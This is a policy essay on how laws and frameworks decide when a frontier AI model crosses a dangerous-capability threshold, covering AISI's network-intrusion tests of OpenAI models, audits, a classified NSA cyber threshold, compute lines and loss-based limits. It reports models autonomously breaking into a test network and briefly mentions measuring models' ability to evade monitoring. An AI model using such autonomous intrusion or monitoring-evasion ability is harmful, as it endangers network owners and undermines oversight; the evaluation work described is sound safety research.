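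The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 78% on its true success rate there. The same method gives an upper bound after a run of failures. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

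But a mistake in the set-up weakens that conclusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network.

The test bears mainly on one of the two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical condition, which is to carry out a novel attack "end-to-end" on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Whether an attack that begins with a foothold is "end-to-end" depends on where one thinks an attack starts. People could also disagree about how "hardened" the network was, because it had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. The evidence for "novel" is stronger, because AISI observed both models forming hypotheses, running experiments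 and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI's reading of the condition is reasonable, especially since OpenAI had other evidence for the rating. But AISI used judgement to reach it, as OpenAI had. AISI also disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, so readers can distinguish breaking in from moving around once inside.

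### Confirming a rating and imposing one

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published these results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November with the same rating. In both cases AISI confirmed a decision OpenAI had made itself. This is evidence that OpenAI did not rate the models too high, but a company that rates its model too low puts the public in greater danger.

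If AISI had found that a model rated High could break into Zero Energy every time, it could have told OpenAI and perhaps the public, but OpenAI's leadership would still have decided the model's rating. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, and cannot overrule a company's rating. By contrast, the European Commission can itself designate a model under the EU's AI Act.

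An evaluator without such power can still embarrass a developer that understates a rating, provided it tests models the developer considers safe as well as those it has flagged. AISI tested one such model, Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical. Sol failed every attempt, which fits OpenAI's rating, although Thesis9 notes that AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the Zero Energy range, so the results don't yet show whether OpenAI's competitors rate their models as strictly.

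### What an auditor can check

Somebody has to examine a company's records to find out whether it ignored its own safety staff or left a bad result out of a report, because capability tests can't reveal either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that independent auditors should do this for AI developers, much as accountants do for company finances. The paper contends that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest.

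The proposed auditors would have access to the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and data on how the company allocates its computing power. They could also interview staff. At OpenAI, this access would show whether leadership had rejected a finding by the Safety Advisory Group that a threshold had been crossed. Auditors would choose their own measures where a company's preferred ones were inadequate. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not shape its conclusions.

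Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues propose this level for frontier AI generally. They propose the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with auditors getting more confidential access and relying less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore miss a test result that a company was determined to hide.

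A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one that is too strict. The proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a gap before people move between audit firms and developers. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which could expect more work if governments adopted the proposals. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, though developers have a larger financial interest in rejecting them.

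The comparison with accounting fits some parts of a capability trigger better than others. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, with the token budget it reported, and whether the right people approved the result. These are mostly questions of fact, but an auditor has no settled professional standard for deciding whether the result amounts to "meaningful" uplift. If the law does not specify what counts as meaningful, auditing moves the judgement from the company to the auditor without making it more predictable.

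### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

Six companies accepted outside audits in principle on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

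This goes beyond OpenAI's framework, under which the company decides whether a release needs outside testing. It also gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive. But the outside auditor assesses the controls, not the rating. It could find that OpenAI's monitoring worked as intended without deciding whether Astra was Critical. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes its reference to future laws as vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

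Illinois's SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Yearly audits suit procedures that change slowly better than they suit ratings, because OpenAI released two generations of models rated Critical in under three months. If an auditor found the following spring that the company had misread its own threshold, customers would already have had the models since the autumn.

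Outsiders who work inside the company all year could raise objections sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could follow a rating as it develops and object before the release, though they might find objecting harder after a year among the same colleagues. A developer that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave, which is a reason to put their access into law.

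### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects sensitive government networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

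The order's wording leaves some doubt about how much the director decides. The determination just mentioned is the choice of a threshold. Deciding whether a particular model has reached it is a separate step, for which the order says only that developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out. The natural reading is that the director does both, since the classified tests exist to assess particular models, but the order could have been clearer about what the director certifies.

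Designation imposes no duty on the developer. Officials had to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company can also help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

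An earlier draft proposed a review of 90 days, and PPC Land, a trade news site, links the shorter period to objections from industry. Thirty days is probably enough for many computer security tests; AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Thirty days would be far too short for a laboratory trial with novices, but the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it.

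The government's access depends on the developers' goodwill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

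### A rule that only officials can read

If the classified threshold were a score of 60% on a secret set of 50 network attacks, an official would only have to check a model's score against it. If the director had fixed the number before the developer trained its model, the threshold would seem to meet Kaplow's criterion for a rule, but the developer couldn't plan around it without knowing the number.

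The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the same restriction applies to the threshold. A company that officials have told about the threshold can treat it as a rule, while a competitor that knows only the words "advanced cyber capabilities" faces something closer to a standard. That competitor also lacks the published decisions that would normally help people predict how an official will apply a standard. The public can't tell whether the threshold is fixed, because the director could raise it after seeing a model's score without anyone outside the process knowing.

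Some of this secrecy is justified for security reasons. Publishing a test that uses undisclosed flaws in real software would reveal those flaws to attackers. Secrecy also protects a test from the contamination and gaming that affect published ones. Publishing a detailed threshold might reveal which attacks the government believes it can't stop.

These reasons for secrecy are stronger for the test tasks than for the threshold condition. Driving examiners keep the exact questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The NSA could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep secret the networks it tests on. An attacker would learn little from the announcement beyond what OpenAI has already published in its description of Critical ability.

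The order does not classify the voluntary framework, but when the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, it would not disclose its contents or which companies had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. All three had welcomed the order in June, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to many more companies, but a small developer outside those talks would have had less notice than its largest competitors.

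Secret criteria also give officials more room to treat similar models differently. An administration could designate the models of a company it disliked and spare those of an ally, and neither company could compare its case with the other's. The NSA has a reason to designate many models, because it spies on foreign networks and would value early access to a model that finds unknown flaws. An administration that wants fast releases has a reason to designate few. Because the scheme is voluntary, a mistaken designation does a developer little harm for now, but these objections would become much more serious if Congress attached duties to the same classified threshold.

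The government can also act outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing must weigh the chance that officials will use what they learn to restrict it.

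### When deciders disagree

OpenAI and AISI agreed about Astra, so nobody had to decide whose view would prevail. A law that relied on several decision-makers would need a way to combine their judgments. In this invented example, a developer, an outside evaluator and a government agency each correctly identify 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones.

| The duty applies if | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
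|---|---|---|
| Any one of them finds a crossing | 99% | 27% |
| At least two find a crossing | 90% | 3% |
| All three find a crossing | 51% | 0.1% |

A majority does better than any single decider on both counts. But the calculation assumes that the developer, the evaluator and the agency make their mistakes independently. If the evaluator and the agency both rely on the developer's test results, they will probably miss the same dangerous models, and their two extra votes will add little. AISI's new range provided more independent evidence than another reading of OpenAI's scores would have.

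Voting also makes sense only if everyone is applying the same condition. OpenAI could correctly rate a model Critical under its framework while the NSA correctly found it below the classified threshold, because the two may measure different abilities. A company told that its model was not "covered" might then present that finding as evidence that the model is safe, and the public could not know what the government had ruled out.

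The law also has to specify what happens during a dispute. If the developer's rating stands until someone overturns it, delay helps the developer, and the model may be off the market before the dispute is resolved. If the strictest rating stands, an overcautious evaluator can hold up a harmless product. With graded safeguards, monitoring could begin as soon as any decision-maker found that the model had crossed the threshold, while a halt could wait for a second opinion.

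### Appeals and the courts

A developer that disagrees with a designation under Executive Order 14409 can't rely on the order to challenge it, because under Section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the government. The developer might instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. But courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a designation that leads to a voluntary meeting may have none. A designation under a compulsory scheme would be easier to challenge because it would affect the developer's rights.

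Appeals also tend to challenge findings that a threshold has been crossed, rather than findings that it hasn't. A developer has the money and the motive to contest a finding that its model is dangerous. If the certifier wrongly finds the model harmless, the people at risk don't know they are at risk, and they would struggle to prove to a court that the decision had injured them. OpenAI's board can reverse a finding that a model is harmless, but the company's framework gives outsiders no right to request a reversal. A legislature could correct the imbalance by letting an accredited evaluator or a second agency refer a finding of "not crossed" for review.

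Judges would not have to repeat the tests. American federal judges would probably treat the meaning of the condition and the finding about the model as separate questions. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, unless the legislature has delegated the choice to the agency. A judge might therefore decide what "meaningful uplift" means. The agency would have the advantage on the scientific finding, because the Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas* (1983) that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

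Courts defer to agencies only up to a point. The appeals court could strike down the standard for aluminium smelter waste without running its own leaching test because the record already showed that the official test had given the wrong answer. A court reviewing a finding like AISI's could ask whether the agency had disclosed the set-up error and explained why its conclusion still held, and could send the decision back if the agency had ignored the error. If the test was classified, the judge might have to read the evidence in private, and the developer's lawyers might never see the part they most needed to dispute.

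When a court sends a finding back to the agency, the time needed to replace it depends on the test. A dozen new runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000 at the median price, and an agency could finish them within days by running them in parallel. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, by contrast, took more than a year. A developer that successfully challenged a biological finding might therefore have to wait through several generations of models before the agency reached a new finding on the model it wanted to sell.

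## Combining capability tests with numeric lines

Counting the operations in a training run does not require a year-long laboratory trial. This is partly why the frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU all contain a compute threshold, which they combine with some judgement about what models can do. The threshold can serve one of three purposes.

| Combination | What the number decides | What a developer knows before training | What stays open |
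|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Which models somebody must test | Whether it will have to test | Whether the results bring further duties |
| Rebuttable presumption | Which models count as having the ability unless the developer shows otherwise | That the duties apply by default | Whether the regulator will accept a rebuttal |
| Delegation | Which developers must write thresholds of their own | That it must publish thresholds and keep to them | How a court will read what it wrote |

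### Screening by training compute

The main arguments for compute lines are timing and cost. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a regulator can verify the count afterwards. Frontier training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high line also spares small companies and universities. The article recommends using the line to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute alone is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, used a line of 10^26 operations in roughly this way, to decide which developers had to report to the government.

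Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the autumn of 2024, defends a two-stage system in which developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts only the models found to have them. Without the threshold, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no risk. Other ways of choosing which models to test, such as counting users, work only after release.

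To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of which have a dangerous ability, and a full set of tests costs $0.5 million per model and is always accurate.

| Who must test | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers above a high line | 20 | $10 million | 8 |
| Developers above a lower line | 60 | $30 million | 9 |
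| Everyone | 1,000 | $500 million | 10 |

Lowering the line to find one more dangerous model costs $20 million, and finding the last one costs another $470 million. A developer whose harmless model falls above a screening line only has to do a round of testing, so a legislature can set that line lower than one that imposes heavy duties by itself.

A screen gives a developer certainty only below the line, where a company planning a small training run can ignore the law. A company planning a large run knows that it must test, but it can't be sure whether it will then face restrictions, because that depends on the threshold condition and the test protocol, which are both open to doubt.

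### What a compute line misses

A compute line becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's line of 10^25.

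Developers can also move computation out of a model's training. In Ansari's illustration, a model that answers once needs 10^26 training operations to gain an ability, while one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer needs 10^24 for the same ability. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and reproduces much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

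Extra compute reduces a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly, but its abilities can improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that complete success is often what matters anyway, and this is true of cyberattacks.

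On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 line. This is the strongest recent evidence against the line. Its implications for the law depend on which operations Anthropic counted.

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. SB 53 also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If Kaplan had counted only pretraining, some of those Claude models might have been over the statutory line. But according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the later stages. Its count therefore matches the law's on this point, and the models do seem to be below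 California's line. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, guessed that these models include several versions of Claude Opus.

The EU's count is even broader because it includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 doesn't mention this computing, and lawyers could argue about whether it is part of the "original training run". But the EU's lower line matters more than the difference in counting. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be below California's line but at eight times the EU's.

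Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The count is therefore easy to check only with access to the company's records, and under SB 53 the developer does the counting. His remark also casts some doubt on forecasts of how many models a line will cover. Maldonado cites a projection from Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that a line meant for a handful of systems will soon cover many. If outsiders overestimate compute, fewer models will cross the line than projected.

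These figures weaken Transformer's argument for a high screening line, which assumed that the most capable language models would be those trained with the most compute. Transformer anticipated this problem and suggested, among other things, testing any model with abilities *similar* to those of models above the line, though it admitted this was "a bit of a fudge". Applying that clause requires measuring the abilities of models below the line, which the screen was supposed to make unnecessary, so lowering the line is simpler.

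### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a capability test and treats compute as evidence that a model meets it. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model with these capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

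Officials would struggle to compare every new model with the best in the world. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they will usually know before training ends that a model will cross the line.

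When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

Maldonado describes a rebuttal as showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. The Act's wording on rebuttals refers to risks rather than capabilities, but it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer that proves its model lacks them should succeed. It is less clear whether the developer of a frontier model could succeed by pointing to strong safeguards.

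Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations and expects the model to be well behind the leading ones. It knows from the start that it must notify the Commission and that the duties apply by default. It can submit predicted test scores immediately to seek an exemption, but scores from the finished model will be far more convincing. The company can therefore plan around the presumption, but whether it gets the exemption depends on a later judgement.

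The definition of "high-impact" also depends on the most advanced models, which improve every few months, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. More and more companies above the threshold will therefore be able to show that their models trail the leading ones. But a model doesn't become safer because better ones exist. If it can help a novice make a biological weapon this year, it can still do so in three years, when several models have surpassed it and its capabilities would no longer be high-impact under a literal reading of Article 3.

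The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. The criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. They also cover test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, and its reach in the European market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

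Annex XIII gives these criteria no weights, so designation is a standard by Kaplow's definition, even though several of the criteria are numbers. A small model with excellent scores in virology and few customers might or might not be designated. The developer can ask for a reassessment of a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which will help other companies guess whether their own models will be designated, although a list of names doesn't show how the Commission weighed the criteria.

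The Commission can also amend the 10^25 line without a new act of parliament, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's agencies must review SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Once a model counts as having systemic risk, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must set its own capability thresholds. The Code names four kinds of risk, which Maldonado lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what models can do, and it may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may go ahead with the model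 only if it decides that the risk is acceptable.

The Code usefully limits the developer's choice of tiers by requiring that they be measurable and that the model has not yet reached at least one of them. "Science graduates succeed twice as often" would count as measurable, but "meaningful uplift" hardly would without a protocol and a cut-off. A company whose model has passed every tier must define a higher one before its next model reaches it, and estimate when that will happen. By Kaplow's criterion, both requirements make the tiers more like rules, because the company must settle more of their content early.

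The Code doesn't fix how high any tier must be, so a developer could set its unreached tier so high that it never constrains a release. The AI Office, which receives the developer's framework, would then have to argue that the tier was not "appropriate", a word the Code leaves open to interpretation.

### Thresholds that developers write

California gives developers more discretion than the EU does. SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards based on the results. The duty begins when a developer starts training a model above the compute line. The statute allows several tiers but does not require any particular tier or require that tiers be measurable.

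New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began with a compute threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", an open standard that a court would have had to interpret. The 2026 amendments dropped that standard and adopted California's approach, under which the developer publishes a framework containing its own thresholds. Illinois also uses California's definition of a frontier model, but adds outside audits.

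A duty on companies to write their own thresholds doesn't fit well on either side of Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. The requirement to publish a framework is a rule, because anyone can check whether a company is large enough to be covered and has published one. But in Posner's terms, the legislature has delegated to the regulated company the decision about which models are too dangerous, rather than making that decision itself or leaving it to a court. Because the company must then comply with its own framework, its wording has legal force, and the company chooses how far the trigger is a rule or a standard.

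That choice puts companies that write precise thresholds at a disadvantage. Suppose one company promises stronger security for any model that solves half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges, the cut-off in METR's example. Another promises it for any model that "significantly increases" the risk of cyberattacks. Both then release models that solve 52% of the challenges, without strengthening security. The first company has broken its framework and therefore the law, while the second can argue that the increase in risk was not significant. Both complied with the duty to define thresholds, but the company with the clearer threshold is exposed to a penalty of up to $1 million.

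The first company could also have lawfully raised the cut-off before the release, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute limits evasion mainly by making it visible and by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) offers the best defence of this arrangement. Lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws by letting the companies, which have the expertise, design their own practices and requiring them to disclose their reasons. On this view, differences between the companies' thresholds matter less because lawmakers can learn from them. The defence is weaker if fear of liability leads every company to use the word "significantly"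 in its thresholds, since lawmakers can't learn much from comparing vague thresholds.

California may not rely on delegation for long. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an 18 November announcement, refers to next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Measuring capability with one number

If compute is a poor proxy for ability, a law could instead use a score for ability itself. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula, which with the curve written out is

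score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Given enough models with overlapping tests, a computer can work backwards from the scores to the values of *C*.

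The Epoch Capabilities Index lets evaluators compare two models that never took the same test, and a harder benchmark can replace a saturated one without ending the series. Anthropic computes a version of the index from its own and outside benchmarks, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the company introduced it in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

An index score would still cause problems as a legal line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a statute set its line at 155, nobody could tell from that estimate whether the model had crossed it. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so adding a benchmark can change an old model's score, and with it the legal position of a company that has done nothing. The scale can also change. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores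 it at 150, only because it redefined the units.

A general index is also a weak measure of any particular danger. A developer that removes hacking material from its training data, as Moonshot did, could make its model less dangerous while barely changing its average score across dozens of benchmarks.

### Units of unequal size

Lewis's main criticism, which applies to every such measure, is that AI capability has no equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. The step from 20 to 21 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 30 to 31. But if one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, yet nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

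The index only appears to solve this problem, because its equal steps come from the formula. Its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. A change in the scores may also reflect the benchmarks rather than the models, since people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. Lewis thinks a shared fault in the measurements may explain some of that agreement.

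METR's time horizons, which measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, have the same weakness. Lewis calculates that if each extra hour were an equal step in ability, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all AI progress before Opus 4.5.

This criticism is less damaging to a capability trigger than it sounds, because a law that applies to every model scoring above 155 only requires that more dangerous models score higher. Lewis accepts that measurements usually get this order roughly right. Equal units matter when a law depends on differences between scores. A safety margin of "ten points below the line" might be large at one part of the scale and trivial at another, and a limit of "five points of progress a year" would permit an unknown amount of real change.

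### A limit based on pretraining loss

The latest proposal for a common scale comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggests that developers track how well their models predict text after pretraining. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss.

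According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones.

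He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The passage, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, gives the example of a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would be a numeric line, so a developer could see during training that a model's loss was approaching it, before running any dangerous-capability tests. The condition for crossing the limit would be equally clear only if the industry defined the milestone precisely.

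Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists three. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises solving problems. Second, developers can shift the number by rearranging the training or reformatting the evaluation. Third, a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which use Anthropic's version of the capability index, illustrate the first drawback.

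| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss ranks GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order of capability. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

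Two other estimates suggest how much progress a limit on loss would allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of that period's progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with the same loss, index scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

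Companies also can't compare their numbers directly, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the words into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. The second company then appears to have passed Pachocki's window, though its model is no better. Davidmanheim thinks this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. A third party could fix the problem fairly easily by scoring every company's model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

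Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot that immediately, but might not be able to tell whether an unusual training objective was an improvement or a way to evade the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress would speed up suddenly if the limit were lifted or broken.

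Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, on the condition that a reasonable third party decides who has crossed the limit. Their reasons are that it would slow development and that companies could amend a flawed standard. Pachocki's post does not say who would decide. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would miss less than measuring loss alone, but it would again raise the question of what to do when the measures disagree, a problem Anthropic faced with its six biological tests of Claude Opus 4.

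### Proposals for a federal definition

Congress has so far leaned towards copying California. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, uses the same line of 10^26 operations. Maldonado would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on the capabilities that these laws target. The centre would consult companies and update the definition regularly. Anthropic's legislative proposal is also based on dangerous capabilities, and Executive Order 14409 already directs officials to set a classified threshold for hacking ability.

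A published federal definition would fix the main weakness of delegation, since every developer would face the same threshold condition. If the centre also published the tests and cut-offs before companies trained their models, the definition would work as a rule until the next update. Each update would again make it uncertain whether models then in training were covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and wants governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. That flexibility is valuable to a regulator, but a developer eighteen months from release would be planning around a test that might be replaced.

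A capability definition also can't trigger duties before training, so Congress would probably have to keep a numeric line for early notice and use the capability definition for all later duties.

Maldonado wants the definition to track the models with the most dangerous capabilities and also to keep the category small. Both are possible now because only a few companies can build such models, but the two aims will conflict as training gets cheaper. By 2030, models with the most worrying abilities of 2026 may be ordinary. A definition tied to the frontier would then leave them out, while one based on danger might cover hundreds of models. Congress would have to tell the centre which definition to use.
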